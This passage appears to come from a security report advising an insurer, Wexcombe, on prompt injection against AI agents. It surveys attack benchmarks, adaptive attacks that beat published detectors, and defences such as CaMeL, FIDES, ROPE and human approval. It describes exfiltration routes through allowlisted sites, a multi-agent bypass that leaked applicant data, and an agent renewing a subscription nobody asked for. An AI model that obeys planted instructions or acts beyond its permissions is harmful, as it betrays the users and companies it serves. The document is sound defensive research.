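AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the most popular benchmark for these defences. An agent carries out tasks in simulated settings such as a bank, a travel service and an office chat system, where some of the tool results contain planted instructions. The software checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused every task would never obey an attacker but would be useless to the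 user.

AgentDojo's standard attack uses text written in advance, so a defence can do well against it just by recognising that text. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what happened and tries a different attack.

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive tests on seven defences and an undefended model, recording the most successful attack in each case. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% in the fixed tests to 41.8% in the adaptive ones. Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen for their vulnerability.

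### Twelve published defences

The experiment on 12 defences mentioned earlier gives the clearest evidence that fixed tests can mislead. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Ten of the defences were mainly for prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
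|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% against each |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

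Several of these defences had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time, respectively.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

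Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and did not study how much effort that would take, so these figures do not estimate what a typical criminal would achieve. Their automated search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real product might hide. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they found that attacks could also get past several detectors used together.

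Ma and colleagues later showed that an attacker doesn't need those advantages. Their automated attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to revise its text. When agents used the older GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from 0% to 4.6%. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 just 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any detector tested with that model would have looked effective.

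Attack success also depended heavily on the user's request. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the whole task ("change my address to this one") and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to a document ("do everything on my to-do list"). An attacker can write the planted instruction as an ordinary entry on the to-do list, which gives a detector little to recognise.

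### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line tasks, such as fixing software and managing files. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios and recorded 41,824 attacked runs, including 26,220 with no added defence. In the runs with no added defence, an LLM judged attacks successful 19.6% of the time on average. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file, gave a rate of 15.4%.

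Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. That model's runs often ended early because they reached a spending limit. Automatic checks detected successful attacks in 11.4% of its runs, and a comparison with human reviewers showed that the judge tended to miss some successful attacks. The next-lowest rate was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano.

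More capable models were not always safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, about three times as often as those on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in its work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work could easily have missed the attack. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs.

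Nguyen and colleagues then tried five added defences with five models, on tasks where attacks had worked especially well:

| Added defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands | 14.3% |
| Labels around each piece of outside text | About 26% |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | About 42% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

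A few lines in the system prompt did better than either guard model. The guards are classifiers designed to detect harmful conversations, so they were poorly suited to finding instructions in files. The prompt's effect on useful work varied by model, raising the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowering it by 16.9 points for a Gemma model.

The good result for simple instructions is consistent with the poor results that Nasr and colleagues obtained for spotlighting and sandwiching, because INFUSE used attacks built from prepared templates, while Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks that would beat each defence. Wexcombe should therefore add such instructions to its system prompts, since they take almost no effort to add, but should not expect them to stop a determined attacker.

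The software around the model also affected the results. When the researchers replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in Claude Code or Codex, only 22.4% worked again. A company can't assume that a model's score in one agent will apply to another.

### Google DeepMind's tests

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports on a large public contest to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Nguyen and colleagues put the number of successful attacks at over 8,000, roughly 3% of the attempts.

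Newer models do much better against attacks carried over from that contest. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail against these attacks less than 1% of the time. They asked whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection.

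They built 100 new scenarios and had 16 AI agents work together on each, with up to 320 attempts in total. A model resisted a scenario only if every attempt failed. These are the results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
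| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The most robust model therefore failed in 34 of the 100 scenarios, even though recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks from the contest. Both results can be true because the tests differ in several ways.

The contest attacks were old text written to beat earlier models, while the agents in the new test wrote fresh text for each scenario and learned from every failure. The results depended heavily on the attacking agent's ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% of scenarios over 150 attempts when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only 31% when it was Gemini 4 Argon.

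The attacker's goals in these tests are harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure reading in a health tracker. A model might refuse to send a stranger someone's passwords because it recognises theft, yet follow a less suspicious instruction from the same stranger. Harmless goals remove that cue, so they test more directly whether a model keeps to the user's request. The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker could steal data, although Kurakin and colleagues point out that several harmless-looking steps can combine to cause harm.

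In the main test, the researchers switched off the injection defences that Google normally runs around Gemini. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those defences on and used another model, GLM-5.3, to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. GLM-5.3 succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 99 out of 100 in the main test. The attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts also differed between the tests, so the results don't show how much the defences helped.

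An attack's success rate per scenario can be far higher than its rate per attempt. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34% of scenarios. If the attackers used all 320 attempts allowed in each of the 66 scenarios where they failed, they made 21,120 failed attempts in those scenarios alone. With one success in each of the other 34 scenarios, the success rate per attempt would be at most 34 / 21,120, or about 0.16%.

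### What developers report about their own models

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, one attempt without extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
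| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct injection by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect injection | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| Recent Gemini models, October 2026 | Attacks carried over from the public contest | Under 1% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The Decoder gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Gemini figure comes from Kurakin and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection.

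These numbers can't fairly be used to rank the three companies, because their tests used different attackers and tasks, and some measured success on a single attempt while others measured it after many. TechRepublic also warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system.

Comparisons within one developer's results are more useful. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but often failed when it operated a graphical interface, so a score from one kind of work is a poor guide to performance in another. Its results also show that assuming attempts are independent can overstate an attacker's chances. With a 17.8% chance each time, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable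 to others.

For OpenAI's models, the difference between direct and indirect injection matters most. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often in the indirect tests as in the direct ones. A company that looked only at the 0.05% failure rate in the direct tests would greatly overestimate how safely the model reads email.

### How much training has achieved

Recent models resist ordinary attacks well. Kurakin and colleagues say the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on new leading models by mid-2025. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the attacks carried over from the contest support this. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models on the same test shows continued progress.

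Models that resist injection probably do so largely because they were trained to, since general ability doesn't seem to be enough. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet each resisted only one scenario in 100. A buyer's choice of model can therefore matter more than any detector added to the model. If most of the hostile emails that reach Wexcombe reuse known text, a resistant model will ignore nearly all of them.

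Developers have also improved how they train models. Nasr and colleagues note that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed, but adversarial training, which keeps searching for new attacks, made them meaningfully more robust. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns by competing against the model it is meant to strengthen.

None of these defences guarantees protection, and a model's score can get worse after its release. Wexcombe might use the same model for a year while attackers switch to stronger ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 79% to 31% only because the attacker changed.

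A repair firm emailing a claims handler would usually have fewer chances than the agents in Google DeepMind's test. It might never learn why an attempt failed, and hundreds of strange emails would attract attention. However, an attacker with an account for the same product could practise there first and send Wexcombe only the version that worked. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on a hardened model alone. Ma and colleagues found that some defences that restrict an agent's actions resisted adaptive attackers much better than detectors did.

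## Designing systems that stay safe when the model is deceived

Even if a company can't rely on its model to resist every hostile email, it can limit the harm when the model fails. NIST (2025) and the UK's NCSC advise designers to assume that an attacker can deceive the model. David C of the NCSC defines the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He therefore wants designers to focus on non-LLM safeguards that restrict what the system can do.

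By this test, Wexcombe's mail copilot needs much more protection than its policy search, which can only return text.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. He advises users never to combine all three.

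Wexcombe's copilot clearly has the first two abilities, because it can open claims files and anyone can email a handler. The third is less obvious, since the handler sends the replies. But in EchoLeak and ReLeak, data left through images and saved files without anyone sending a message. Wexcombe should assume that its copilot has all three abilities unless the supplier has closed every such route.

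Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers fraudulent payments and deleted files.

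| Property removed | Change to Wexcombe's copilot | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only colleagues' mail | Help with mail from customers and suppliers |
| Private data | It can't open claims files or old mail | Replies that depend on the details of a claim |
| Outside communication and changes | A handler reviews every message, and software blocks automatic requests to outside servers | Replies sent without supervision |

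The third option suits Wexcombe best, because handlers already send the replies themselves. Willison also considers outgoing communication the easiest to restrict of the three abilities he describes. Meta warns, however, that a user may confirm an action without thinking, and that the rule doesn't prevent false answers.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could research repair methods online, then permanently lose its internet connection before it opens any claims files. Any hostile text from the web would stay in its context and could distort its work, but the agent could no longer send the files out.

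### Two models with different permissions

In 2023, Willison proposed a less drastic measure than removing a whole ability. His Dual LLM pattern splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without reading its contents.

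CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known version. Suppose a handler asks it to summarise a repair firm's latest email and send the summary to a manager. The privileged model writes a short program from that request alone:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender=repair_firm)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", email)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

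Ordinary software then runs the program. If the email contains an instruction to send the firm a rival's quote, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model has no way to act on it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that even with a fixed plan, an attacker may manipulate the data in a correctly chosen action. If the handler asks the system to pay the firm's invoice, the plan has to include a payment, but a forged email could supply the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks this against a policy before each tool call. Wexcombe's policy could allow a payment only if the account number came from its supplier register.

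CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and put a malicious instruction in a database. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data. But the main agent included a summary of that text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent emailed private data about job applicants to an outside address.

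The researchers' extension of CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The 0.2% may understate the risk of the original design, because an attacker who knew about the gap between agents would target it.

### Labels that block a payment and a message

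*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Text derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

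Suppose Wexcombe tests a copilot that can pay invoices and send mail by itself. A handler asks it to deal with the morning's repair mail. Firm A's email contains instructions to pay the firm £8,000 and send it firm B's quote. The copilot reads both firms' emails:

| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Firm A's email | Untrusted | The handler and firm A |
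| Firm B's quote | Untrusted | The handler and firm B |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | Untrusted | The handler only |

The readers in the last row are the people who appear in both lists:

$$\{\text{handler},\,A\}\cap\{\text{handler},\,B\}=\{\text{handler}\}$$

The email deceives the model, which requests the payment and the message. Wexcombe's policy allows payments only when the request comes from a trusted context, so the software blocks the payment. It also blocks the message, because firm A is not a permitted reader. Neither check depends on whether the email looks malicious, so better wording would not help the attacker.

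These rules alone would make the copilot almost useless, because a single email from an outsider would block every later payment. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, so the planning model's context stays trusted. The model can open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it can do next.

A compromise is to ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. "Does this email ask for a meeting?" allows only yes or no, so the email can influence the plan by at most one bit of information. Wexcombe could accept that risk for a calendar entry, but should not for "Should we pay this invoice?", because a single wrong answer could cost thousands of pounds.

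FIDES controls where data goes directly, but someone who can observe the agent's actions may still learn a little from which ones it takes and in what order.

### Checking where each value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and plan freely, but checks the sensitive values in each action, such as the account that will receive a payment. Before the task starts, an LLM reads the user's request and other trusted information and sets a rule for each sensitive value. Depending on the rule, the value may come from the request, from an authenticated source named in the request, or from protected records such as past payments. Software without an LLM then checks each value against its rule before the action goes ahead.

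If a handler asks the agent to pay a firm's usual account, an account number that appears only in a stranger's email fails the check. But if the handler asks it to pay the account given in the firm's latest email, the check may accept whatever number the firm supplied. ROPE can therefore stop an impostor more easily than it can stop a dishonest firm that the handler has chosen to trust.

### Security and completed tasks

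| Design and test | Attack success, undefended to defended | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% to 0.3% | 63.2% to 28.1% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks to none | 70–99% to 41–59%, depending on the type of work |
| ROPE, AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% to 0.3% | 46.7% to 36.7% |

The CaMeL figures are for adaptive attacks and come from the AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues. The three rows cover different models and tasks, so they don't show which design is best. All three designs stopped nearly every attack but reduced the amount of useful work.

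Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks against FIDES after inspecting three that the benchmark's automatic scoring had counted as successes and deciding that none was a real breach. Some attacks of this kind, for example, altered the text without violating a policy. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas Wexcombe would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attackers will write.

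A basic agent with the same policy checks also stopped every attack, so the security came from the checks. The variables in FIDES let it complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked, and it completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at using the variables.

ROPE kept attack success at 0.2–0.3% with all four models its designers tested, and agents using it still completed up to 84% of the tasks that an undefended agent completed. With GPT-4o-mini the figure was 79%, compared with between 14% and 39% for three rival designs, DRIFT, Progent and PFI. Outside researchers have not yet had much time to attack ROPE.

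Separation also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input.

### Whether the lost work is worth it

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons are unfair to secure designs. The tests let the undefended agent act freely, but a careful company would make a person approve every action with consequences. FIDES needs a person's approval only when an action fails the policy check.

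The researchers therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, the researchers' improved version of FIDES, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps that need approval. These results are a good argument for companies that require approval, but a weaker one for companies that already let their agents act unsupervised, because they would mainly notice the work their agents no longer completed.

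PRUDENTIA also lets a user approve a source of data instead of each action. If an email labelled untrusted contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once, which relabels it as trusted, instead of answering ten requests. But that approval also covers any malicious task hidden among the ten, so the user has to read the email carefully.

### Plans that depend on untrusted text

Some jobs can't start with a complete plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a program may fail because a component is missing, and that nobody debugging it knows beforehand which files they will have to open. Wexcombe's code agent will often get stuck if it can't change its plan after reading an error message, but if it can, whoever wrote the message may influence the new plan.

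Current benchmarks may understate how often this happens. According to Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to revise its plan or policy. Real office work could require such revisions much more often, in which case the completion rates above are too optimistic.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues would let an LLM approve some changes, but only after the software has reduced the evidence to a narrow, structured form. The LLM might receive "the agent requests access to this log file", for example, without the error message that prompted the request. This makes the LLM harder to deceive but doesn't guarantee that it will choose correctly. A person would still need to make some decisions, such as whether to install an unfamiliar package that looks relevant.

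### The labour of writing policies

Developers also have to write the rules. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a developer who adds a tool server to the company's labelling software has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A server with 40 tools would need 120 of these definitions, functions and policies, any of which could contain a mistake.

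Ready-made policies and broad default labels reduce the work but can be wrong for a particular company. For example, GitHub's tool server can label everything from a private repository as trusted. If Wexcombe copied suppliers' bug reports into its private repository, any instructions an outsider had put in them would be labelled as trusted too. ROPE saves some of this work by adapting its rules to each request, but someone still has to check its list of sensitive values and default rules.

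### False answers

None of these designs reliably stops a hostile email from producing a false summary. In the CaMeL example, the repair firm can't change the recipient, but it may be able to make the quarantined model leave out a customer's complaint. The manager would then receive a permitted but misleading message. Ma, Xiao and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading replies from what ROPE tries to prevent.

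A stricter policy could require a message's contents to come from trusted sources too, but then the copilot couldn't summarise mail from outsiders. Wexcombe could instead show the original email beside the summary and require handlers to read it before making a large payment.

### Approval by a person

Most companies use human approval as a safeguard, but the best available evidence suggests that people are bad at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding task, each tester received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused.

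The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files, but a safeguard that misses 86% of clearly dangerous commands is still a poor last line of defence.

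Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier to check actions instead, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models failed only 0.09% of the time without it. The classifier is also a learned defence, so an attacker may find ways to deceive it. Willison doubts that it could stop an agent from running a malicious package that looks like part of the work.

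Companies can make human approval more effective by asking for it less often. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to judge, though they may also have more opinions about plans. Wexcombe could let its copilot search and draft freely, and require approval only before it makes a payment or messages a new recipient. The approval request should show the recipient, the data and where the data came from.

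### Permissions, outgoing connections and monitoring

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to a particular task. It also warns that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise everything the tool can do. For example, an invoice agent might renew an expiring subscription to keep its work going, even though nobody asked it to sign a new contract. A payment limit wouldn't prevent a small renewal, so the company also needs a separate approval step for new commitments.

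Limits on outgoing connections work only if the permitted addresses are safe. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several failures:

- **Claude Cowork**, an office agent, could connect only to listed sites. The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker with an account could receive a victim's files.
- **Google's Antigravity**, a programming tool, included on its default list a public site that anyone could use to collect data.
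- **Salesforce's Agentforce** trusted an address whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received sales data in a demonstration. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent produces.

Wexcombe should therefore ask both who owns each permitted address and who can receive data there. It should also check the list regularly, because ownership can change.

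Logs help a company discover an attack and work out what it affected. David C suggests recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. OpenAI recommends keeping records that link each action to the agent that took it and the person it was working for. These logs will contain confidential material, so they need protection.

If Wexcombe suspects an injection, it should first stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI advises companies to check that this also ends running tasks and any work the agent has passed to others. Investigators can then find the hostile text, remove copies from documents and memory, and trace what the agent read, changed or sent after taking it in. The evidence for permissions and monitoring comes mostly from incidents and expert advice, because few studies have measured how much harm each one prevents.

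### What vendors had deployed by late 2026

The separation designs have reached developers' tools, but vendors have not made them standard in office assistants. Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The toolkit can hide untrusted text in variables and send it to a quarantined model. GitHub's tool server can attach labels to its results if the user turns the feature on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line code agent, can check those labels for some tools, but this support is experimental.

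Microsoft calls this work a set of prototypes. A company that builds its own agent can use them now, but one that buys a finished copilot depends on its supplier to add them.

OpenAI has a simpler control, Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data, but doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes the product less useful. In August, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

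### The strongest control for each attack

| System | Attack | Strongest available control | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Indirect prompt injection | Labels checked before each action, where the supplier offers them; otherwise human review of messages and blocked outgoing requests | A false summary, or a harmful message that a tired handler approves |
| Copilot | Memory poisoning | A record of each entry's source, and approval before outside text enters memory | A plausible false note that a handler approves |
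| RAG system | Direct prompt injection and prompt extraction | Access based on the user's login, and no secrets in the prompt | Strange answers, and disclosure of the prompt itself |
| RAG system | Retrieval poisoning | Control over who adds documents and which topics each source may cover | A false statement from an approved source |
| RAG system | Extraction of documents | Permission checks before retrieval | Documents that too many people may open |
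| Code agent | Indirect prompt injection | An isolated environment with narrow, short-lived credentials | A hidden flaw in code that a reviewer accepts |
| Code agent | Tampered tools and packages | Reviewed versions that can't update automatically | Malicious code that the review misses, and delayed security fixes |
| Any of the three | Backdoored model | Limits on tools and connections that apply whatever the model outputs | Harmful output that looks like normal work |
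| Any of the three | Evasion of an input filter | Permissions that remain safe when the filter fails | Harmful or misleading text that reaches the user |
| Any of the three | Model extraction | Query limits and detection across accounts, which the model's provider has to run | Slow copying through many accounts |
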